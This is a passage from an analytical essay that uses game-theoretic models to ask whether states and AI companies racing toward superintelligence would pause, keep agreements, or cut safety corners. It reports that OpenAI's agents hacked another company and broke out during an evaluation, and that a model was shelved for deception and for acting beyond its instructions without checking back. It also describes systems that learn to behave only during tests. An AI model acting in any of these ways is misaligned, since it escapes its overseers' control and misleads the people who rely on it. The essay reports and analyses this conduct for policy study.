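| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is 4, each state wants to do what the other does, which they call Trust. When C is 10, pausing is always better, which they call Safe Harmony. A state that pauses alone is still likely to lose to the racer, but it has an 18% chance of winning safely. Pausing alone therefore reduces the overall risk of losing control from 15% to about 12%, which is worthwhile if losing control would be bad enough.

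The fourth world, Subversion, requires a clear leader. Suppose one state would win 90% of the time if both raced or both paused. Once C is above about 1, that state will pause even if the laggard races. But racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%, so the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

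A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W is 0.7, the two thresholds for equal rivals fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because the speed gained by racing is less likely to decide the result. If σ is 0.2 and W is back at 1, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

The 15% risk affects all of these results, but its basis is weak. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of extinction of around 5%, a survey of over 2,700 researchers in which 38–51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. They pick 15% from within that range rather than calculating it. The surveys asked about advanced AI in general, but the model requires an estimate of how much risk a state adds by racing instead of pausing.

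If racing instead carried a 30% risk, equal rivals would join a pause once C was above about 0.6, but neither would pause alone until C was above about 21. The second threshold is so high because the model uses one number for both risk and speed, so a more dangerous race is also a faster one, and a state that pauses alone is even more likely to lose. A lower risk makes a joint pause harder to sustain in the model. The model is good evidence that a pause can be in a state's own interest, but its thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates for the United States and China. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the team's summary for a general audience, also treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question.

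### What if states can respond to cheating?

Governments may be able to choose only how fast to develop AGI, not whether to pause completely. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models that choice. Two countries are developing AGI, and each can proceed at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other’s chance of being first, x, is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

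The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust dilemma if c is larger. The left side is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating alone, multiplied by the winner's advantage. With A at 100, B at 60 and x at 0.2, it comes to 0.3 × 40, or 12 points. Restraint is stable only if the expected harm from acceleration is more than that.

In this model, a country never holds back if the other accelerates. Both face the full danger as soon as either accelerates, so the second country adds no danger by joining in. Roussel and colleagues get a different result because, in their model, a careful country might still win and avert the danger.

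Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one develops AGI. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and each country stays careful until it sees the other accelerate, then accelerates for good. If we ignore what the countries earn from AI before AGI, a country that accelerates first gets the 12-point advantage only if AGI arrives before the other responds. On average that is worth 1.2 points, so restraint is stable once the cost of acceleration exceeds 1.2 instead of 12. If the chance of AGI in each round is 50%, the cost has to exceed 6. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI is far off, and detecting violations quickly matters more as AGI gets closer.

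Repeated play doesn't always help, however. Another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

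### Would any agreement hold?

Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty is "fanciful". He argues in *Situational Awareness* that by the time both governments take AI seriously enough to worry about safety, they will also have realised that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. Either could then break out of a treaty with a secret crash programme. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so neither would have gained much by cheating and building a few more. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would have been less stable, because the first country to build some would have had an enormous advantage.

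*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a social media post by Hunter Ash, who argues that even the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people who worry about AI safety think that building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that kept an agreement not to build one therefore couldn't retaliate if its rival secretly did. Ash concludes that deterrence can't work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

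Ash's figure is right only if loss of control is no worse than winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, a country with an 11% chance of losing control would harm itself by cheating, even if nobody could punish it. Aschenbrenner's point about governments recognizing the importance of AI doesn't settle the matter either, because W/(W + D) stays the same if they come to see both victory and loss of control as twice as important. An agreement becomes less stable only if the value they place on winning grows proportionally more than the harm they expect from losing control.

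A better argument for Aschenbrenner's side is that cheating may be safer than racing. A state that builds while its rival holds back can take its time, so its chance of losing control may be lower than in a close race. Suppose the chance is 20% in a race but only 8% for a state building alone. With W at 100 and D at 900, the cheating state gains 20 points and restraint is no longer stable. Secrecy might cancel this benefit, since the cheating state would have to hurry to finish before anyone noticed and could consult fewer outside experts.

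The rival might also be able to respond before the cheat finishes building its superintelligence. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, discusses a proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other's superintelligence projects much as they deter nuclear attacks. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, even a finished superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens of warheads might survive for retaliation. The risk of retaliation would make winning less valuable and so reduce the temptation to cheat.

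Much depends on whether states could detect a secret project. Katzke and Futerman draw on research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't so widespread that inspections expose other secrets. They think an agreement covering all AI would meet neither condition, but that one covering only superintelligence could work, because building it would require enormous, conspicuous data centres. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Aschenbrenner's worry about secret programmes would then be much harder to answer.

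Aschenbrenner's plan is a version of the entente strategy that Tegmark criticised. Democracies would get about two years ahead, then offer to share the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept because it will know it can't win. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a lead alone might not be enough. If the leader would win 99% of the time when both made the same choice, and the loser got nothing, the laggard would keep racing until C was above about 4.1, compared with 1.6 for an equal rival. It has so little to lose that even a small chance of overtaking is attractive. But if the leader shared enough to halve the winner's advantage, the laggard's threshold would fall to about 1.6 again. So the offer to share may do more than the lead to persuade the laggard not to race, provided that the laggard believes the offer.

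### What if the governments disagree about the risk?

States act on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. If the true chance of losing control were 50% but both governments put it at 5%, they would race as though it were 5%. If they both overestimated a small danger, they might hold back together for a mistaken reason.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures; the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year; and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. This shows that concern has spread. But a government can set up a safety institute and still intend to win, so the evidence doesn't show that any government thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning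 would be good.

Some decision-makers have hinted at how likely they think disaster is. The post on the prisoner's dilemma notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance at 10% or more, which is enough to justify restraint if they think disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance isn't zero. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, though the post's author isn't sure what to make of it. A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, which may give them reason to prefer quick success over long-term safety.

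Most of these models assume that both governments see the danger in the same way. Suppose instead that the United States puts the chance of losing control at 20% and China puts it at 5%, with W at 100 and D at 900 for both. China expects to gain 50 points by building alone, so it will build whatever the United States does. If the United States knows this, it will build too, even though it expects to lose 180 points in a race. The less worried government decides the outcome for both, whichever country it is.

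In the model with a leader and a laggard, the worried government could also pause if it was worried enough. Suppose two equal rivals rate the harm from losing control at 10 and 1. The first would pause and the second would race, but the racer would probably win, so the pause would reduce the overall risk only from 15% to about 12%. A government that rated the harm at 4 would join the race. Convincing one government of the danger therefore achieves little unless the other is convinced too.

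Even shared fears aren't enough if the governments don't know they share them. If both put the chance at 20% but each thinks the other puts it at 5%, each will expect the other to build and will build first if it can. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress common knowledge of the risks, meaning that both governments recognise the danger and each knows that the other does.

A government may not convince its rival that it is worried about racing just by saying so publicly. Every government in these examples does better if its rival holds back, whatever it plans to do itself, so even one that intends to race has good reason to sound worried. Opening its data centres to inspectors would be more convincing, because inspections would do little harm to a government that means to hold back but would expose one that doesn't.

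## Does racing make alignment harder to solve?

In most of the examples so far, the chance of losing control has been fixed. If racing raises that chance, rivalry is part of the alignment problem as well as a reason to care who wins.

Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* makes the basic argument that the faster AI advances, the less time people have to learn how to align it. The months just before superintelligence are probably the most valuable, because researchers can then test their methods on the strongest systems yet. In a close race, researchers lose those months. A developer in a hurry may also skip tests or deploy a system before anyone has checked it properly.

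Secrecy can also make alignment harder. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that American, German and Soviet physicists at first published their main findings on nuclear fission. American scientists began hiding theirs around 1940, once a bomb looked achievable. If AI developers hid their findings, a team that found a flaw in an alignment method couldn't warn the others, and outsiders couldn't check anyone's work.

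### The alignment tax

The temptation to cut corners depends on the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to make a system aligned. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare figure for part of this tax. After its agents hacked into another company, OpenAI began monitoring far more of its training and testing, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring only catches bad behaviour, though, and the tax on a superintelligence could be much larger or smaller.

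If the alignment tax is high, developers may not use a solution that works. Suppose two rivals both know how to align a superintelligence, but the method takes six months. Without it, the leader could finish a system today and its rival could finish one in three months. Skipping the method carries a 50% chance of losing control, and using it cuts that to 5%. As before, winning with an aligned system is worth 100 and losing control is worth 0.

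If the leader takes the six months, the rival can either skip the method and finish first, which is worth 50, or use the method and come second. If the rival values the leader's aligned victory at 60, coming second is worth 0.95 × 60, or 57, so it has no reason to skip the method. If the leader knows this, it can safely use the method too. But if each side values the other's victory at only 20, coming second is worth 19 and the rival will rush. Waiting would leave the leader with half of 20, or 10, so it finishes today. The world then faces a 50% chance of losing control, even though both sides knew how to reduce it to 5%.

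Tegmark's suggestion that companies share their alignment plans wouldn't help here, because both sides already have the method. A faster method would help, because if alignment took two months, the leader could finish it and still be a month ahead.

### How much caution do racers give up?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this choice for any number of teams. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish their AIs.

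A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is its enmity towards the others. In the notation used earlier, e is (W − L)/(W − D). If W is 100, L is 60 and D is 0, enmity is 0.4. If a rival's victory is as bad as loss of control, enmity is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But there was already a 1/n chance that it would win, and in that case the cut costs it ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

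s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1.

The calculation is different when everyone's capability is public. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. It would then get less than s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 if enmity (e) is 0.4, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1.

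Teams might also know their own capability but not anyone else's. In that case the weaker ones take more risk. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1, so that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible gap in capability:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
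| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With more teams, the winner is then more likely to be a strong one, which can be careful and still win.

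The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real µ. The model also assumes that a fully cautious team always succeeds, which the alignment-first view disputes. Suppose full caution succeeds with probability a, so the winner's chance of success is a × s. This leaves the teams' choices unchanged, because it reduces the value of every outcome in the same proportion. Two bitter rivals who know neither team's capability would still choose s = 0.5. Their race would cut the chance of success from 90% to 45% if a is 90%, and from 5% to 2.5% if a is 5%.

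So cutting corners does little additional harm if even the most careful developer would almost certainly fail. It does the most harm when care works but is expensive. People who are pessimistic about alignment can still worry about racing because a depends on how much time researchers get. If Kokotajlo is right that researchers would probably solve the problem given enough time, a race lowers both a and s.

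### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It varies whether the next safest option is for each team to know only its own capability or for all capabilities to be public. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 in the table, public knowledge is safer. If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, however, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public.

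Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins, but in this version a state with performance kᵢ beats a rival with performance kⱼ with probability

e^(m·kᵢ)/(e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant. The number m measures how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. Races are generally more dangerous when m is high, because cutting a little safety then buys a much better chance of winning.

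When states' positions in the race are public knowledge, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous case once decisiveness (m) passes 6.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own caution, because the other can still cause a disaster. When neither state knows its capability and both contribute equally to the danger, the level of safety they choose falls by half if enmity is 1 and by a fifth if enmity is 0.4. This version seems closer to the situation with superintelligence, since the runner-up could also lose control of its system.

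Two Cold War races illustrate how information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information might have prevented that rush, but it had the opposite effect in the space race. The United States did not treat its satellite programme as urgent until Sputnik showed how close the competition was, and it launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

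A large lead may not be reassuring if the rivals are bitter enemies. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that an only moderately hostile laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that line of work.

### Companies and states

Much of this would happen without geopolitics. The teams in these models could be companies in the same city, and OpenAI would have competitors even if China had no AI industry. When capabilities are public and all teams are equally hostile, how careful the leader is depends only on its lead over the nearest rival. If that rival is another American company, removing the Chinese ones wouldn't make the leader any more careful.

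States may still add to the danger because they have more to fear from losing. If a competitor builds aligned superintelligence first, a company loses money and prestige but its staff can expect to share in the benefits, whereas a government may expect to be conquered. Suppose we extend the model to give each rival its own level of enmity. The leader is 0.1 ahead of a domestic competitor with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a foreign rival with an enmity of 1. The domestic competitor alone would limit the leader's safety level to 0.5, but the foreign rival lowers the limit to 0.3. Removing the foreign rival would raise safety to 0.5, while removing only the domestic competitor would leave it at 0.3. If the foreign rival were 0.6 behind, the domestic competitor would set the limit instead, and the foreign rival would matter only if competition at home ended.

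A government can require all its companies to take the same precautions, so that none falls behind the others. International rivalry makes such laws harder to pass. Harvard International Review notes that Sam Altman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned Congress that regulation would slow American companies to China's benefit. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

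But fear of China hasn't ruled out every restriction. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the same administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, and approved access customer by customer. This restricted who could use a finished model, which sets a country back in a race much less than restricting the training of the next one would.

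The best-documented case of safety giving way to a race involves states. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and other scientists were still worried when the government went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, American scientists had by then been pressing ahead without checking necessary calculations, partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

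The scientists considered the danger and reached the correct conclusion. Still, the case shows that a government at war can accept a small risk to everyone on Earth because it fears a rival, even one that turns out to be far behind.

It is harder to show that competition caused a particular AI safety failure. OpenAI admits that before its agents' break-in, it monitored the training and internal use it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools. It may have left that gap because it was in a hurry or because it misjudged where the danger was.

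### Will racers pay for alignment anyway?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2023, a year before *Situational Awareness*, that anyone who wants to win the race should invest heavily in alignment. He reasoned that society wouldn't let a company deploy a system that people thought had, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. The public might pay little attention at first, but that could change quickly, as it did in early 2020, when America went from ignoring covid to locking down within a few weeks. Even without fears of extinction, a company could hardly sell an AI across the economy if it couldn't stop the AI from breaking the law. Present methods rely on people checking an AI's work, which they can't do when it writes, for instance, 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow. The first developer with a convincing solution could therefore be the first to deploy.

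If this is right, Armstrong and colleagues are mistaken to treat safety as purely a disadvantage. A participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of their model, similarly suggested that teams would have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives this argument some support. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company told Axios it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra, and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Later that month OpenAI said that meeting stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t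 Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product, because of alignment tests, despite fierce competition. A simple story about racing wouldn't predict that. But the sacrifice was limited. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. People expected GPT-6.1 mainly to be better at working without human help, and an assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is bad at that. OpenAI also had little reason to think that one release would decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the nuclear scientists became less cautious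 as success seemed nearer, so a developer's behaviour now may be a poor guide to what it would do a few months from superintelligence.

AI laboratories already seem uncomfortable with slowing down alone. Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

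Aschenbrenner's argument is also strongest when people can see a failure before deployment. Imagine 100 systems, of which 40 have dangerous goals, and tests that catch 30 of the 40. Public pressure would stop developers from deploying those 30, but 10 of the 70 systems that pass would still be dangerous. Suppose the developers then retrain the 30 until they pass, but half of them have only learned to behave during tests. All 100 systems would now pass, and 25 would be dangerous. The pressure would have led to a lot of alignment work, but a developer that wanted to look for the remaining failures would lose time to its rivals, even though it was already allowed to deploy its systems.

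Rendall and colleagues also fear that governments, companies and the public will become complacent if early systems seem aligned in tests. They compare this with nuclear deterrence, which people have come to treat as permanently reliable because it hasn't failed yet.

Other failures could happen before anyone decides whether to deploy a model. OpenAI says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and its own agents broke out during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous category of model, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes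 full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

Customers and voters can't put much pressure on a project they don't know about. A company eventually has to reveal its system to sell it, but a government could use a superintelligence for weapons research or espionage without telling the public it exists. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore weakest for the kind of race that worries people most, in which states build superintelligence in secret for military advantage.

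## Would solving alignment make states more willing to race?

In most of the models so far, fear of losing control makes restraint worthwhile. Solving alignment would remove most of that fear. Any race that followed would be less dangerous, but states would also have less reason to avoid one.

### Two predictions

An optimist might expect a solution with an alignment tax close to zero to end the danger. No government wants to lose control of its own AI, so every state would adopt the method out of self-interest. States might still compete to be first, but they would gain little by skipping it.

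A pessimist might expect a solution to alignment to remove the shared danger that made restraint attractive and leave a prize worth fighting for. In the model of rival firms in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a similar implication for states. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable only when the risk is above 10%. Cutting the risk from 20% to 1% would therefore turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI that reliably does what its operators intend might even raise the risk of existential catastrophe, and that researchers should instead aim for AI aligned with democratically chosen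 values.

The optimist and the pessimist could both be right. With W at 100 and D at 900, as in the earlier example, each state expects to lose 180 points in a race with a 20% risk and 9 points in a race with a 1% risk. If the states were going to race anyway, the solution reduces each one's expected loss by 171 points, but if they would otherwise have held back, it adds an expected loss of 9. With these numbers, the solution is worth having unless the chance that they would have held back without it is above 95%.

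### Does a safer race still reward speed?

Whether solving alignment would make states more willing to race depends on how much speed they could still gain by racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races accepts some risk and gets a speed advantage equal in size to that risk. When the risk is 15%, equal rivals will join a pause if losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

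Roussel and colleagues don't calculate what would happen if alignment research cut that risk to 1%, but their formulas can be used to work it out. If the speed advantage shrinks along with the risk, as their model assumes, the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 3.8. If racing still gives a state as much speed as before, the threshold rises to about 38. The difference matters a great deal to a state that considers losing control 10 times as bad as a safe win is good:

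| | Both pause | We race alone | We pause alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% risk | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |
| 1% risk, smaller speed advantage | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 1% risk, same speed advantage | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With the smaller speed advantage, racing against a paused rival raises the state's chance of winning only from 50% to 52%, which isn't worth a 1% risk of disaster. The state pauses whether or not its rival does. With the full speed advantage, racing raises its chance of winning to 82%, so it races whether or not its rival does, and both states end up worse off than if they had paused.

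Even with the smaller advantage, solving alignment would make some states more willing to race. A state that considers losing control three times as bad as winning is good would join a pause at a 15% risk but race at 1%. A state that considers it more than four times as bad would join a pause however small the risk became, because the temptation to race would shrink along with the risk. With the full speed advantage, a perfect solution would make every state race, however bad it considered losing control.

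The smaller advantage is plausible if racing mainly means skipping precautions, because an alignment method that was easy to apply would leave few precautions to skip. But states can also speed up by building more data centres or moving chips from other uses into research, and solving alignment wouldn't make those steps less effective. At a 1% risk, the state in the table would join a pause only if at least five-sixths of the original speed advantage disappeared. Racing against a paused rival would then give it at most about a 56% chance of winning. So low a figure seems implausible if the rival has stopped working on superintelligence altogether, so the pessimist has the better case about agreements to refrain.

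The optimist does better when the alternative to racing is developing AI at a careful pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own speed. They call that speed g, where 1 is the fastest that either firm can develop AI. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety research, then

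- the firms can't keep to a safe pace if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β)
- racing isn't stable if λ is above (1 − g)α
- either outcome is stable in between.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. The two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and λ lies between them, so the firms could settle into either a race or a safe pace. If alignment research makes getting ahead of safety half as dangerous, λ falls to 0.3 and a safe pace is no longer stable. If it instead speeds up safety research, raising g to 0.8, the cut-offs fall to 0.2 and 0.4 and racing is no longer stable. If it does both, either outcome is possible again.

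Faster safety research discourages racing because it lets a careful firm grow at nearly full speed. An alignment method that lets careful developers move faster is therefore more likely to slow a race than one that makes reckless development safer. Fudenberg and Koh study profit-seeking firms, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

States could also respond to safer technology by using more dangerous versions of it. Suppose a state can deploy a weak system with a 2% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 10% risk, and it chooses the weak one. If researchers halve the powerful system's risk, the state may switch, which raises the risk it takes from 2% to 5%. Once the state switches, the research reduces the overall risk only if it brings the powerful system's risk below 2%. Stafford and colleagues find this pattern in their model of technology races between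 states. They also find that safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk when the rivals are bitter enemies, because such states are more willing to use the dangerous version even without the research.

Real decision-makers may pay less attention to the level of risk than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants' unsafe choices followed the state of the competition more than the level of risk. If governments behave the same way, solving alignment might not provoke a race by itself, but seeing a rival pull ahead could.

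### Would every state get the solution?

The first state to find an alignment method may not want to share it, though the optimist assumes that every state will have it. Suppose two equal rivals each face a 15% risk of losing control, and one finds a method that cuts its own risk to 1%. As before, W is 100, D is 900 and the loser loses as much as the winner gains. The state with the method now wants to build. Its rival expects to lose 108 points if it holds back and 79 if it races, so it races.

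The state with the method then expects to lose 65 points, because its more dangerous rival has an even chance of finishing first. Giving the rival the method would cut that loss to 9 points. Sharing is worthwhile unless it raises the rival's chance of winning from 50% to more than 78%.

But if the rival's own risk were 30%, it would expect to lose 154 points by racing, so it would hold back. The state with the method could then build unopposed and gain 90 points. It would have good reason to keep the method secret, since sharing it would bring the rival back into the race.

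*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) offers a precedent for sharing: the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. But better protection against accidental launches doesn't make a missile more destructive. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that advances in AI safety may also make a system more capable or more suitable for deployment. An alignment method could let a rival deploy a superintelligence that it would otherwise be afraid to use.

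### How much would the winner gain?

If a solution removed most of the danger, states' willingness to race would depend much more on the winner's advantage. The state in the earlier example considers losing control 10 times as bad as winning is good. With a 1% risk and the full speed advantage, it would still join a pause if the winner's advantage were below about 0.28 on Roussel and colleagues' scale, which means the loser would get at least 72% of what the winner gets.

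In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much the prize contributes to a race between three AI companies. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan's scenario assumes that the companies get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing power they could use for research, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

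The companies go faster than the common rule because each wants the prize for coming first and counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Removing the competition for the prize before the second cause closes over 90% of the gap in risk, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. These shares fall to 65% and 44% if Gan averages over both orders of removal.

The prize matters less when the danger is small. In Gan's illustrative scenario, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, companies go that fast even without a prize, because they are impatient and disregard the danger to others. A smaller prize therefore slows development most while AI is still dangerous, and could help less once alignment is solved. But the scenario is about companies, and a government that fears conquest may care much more about winning.

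#### Do leads grow?

A small lead could matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader could use its better system to improve faster. The best public evidence of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and sees no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

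The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than other research. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

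Acceleration at one company doesn't show that its lead is growing, since its rivals may be accelerating too. But even a lead that stays the same length in time could become more valuable. If a rival follows the same path as the leader three months later, the gap in capability between them widens as progress speeds up.

In Gan's scenario, the companies take about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and three months to cover the rest. A rival three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. A short lead today would therefore be weak evidence that the winner's advantage will be small.

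#### Can the winner keep its lead?

Rivals might copy the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Anthropic seems to worry about rivals learning from its work. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

A leader that couldn't keep its discoveries to itself would have less reason to hurry. Gan finds that if every company published its findings at once, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, and each company would bear all the extra danger created by its own research. Espionage has a weaker effect because spies take time and steal only some of the findings. A leader that expects theft might also hurry to use its advantage while it lasts.

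Nuclear weapons could limit what a winner can take by force. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the loser might fall far behind economically but would be much harder to conquer.

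That would reduce the winner's advantage, though perhaps not enough to prevent a race. Halving the advantage from 1 to 0.5 would lower the threshold from 38 to about 18, and a state that rated the harm from losing control at 10 would still race. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent, and they compare the attempt to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

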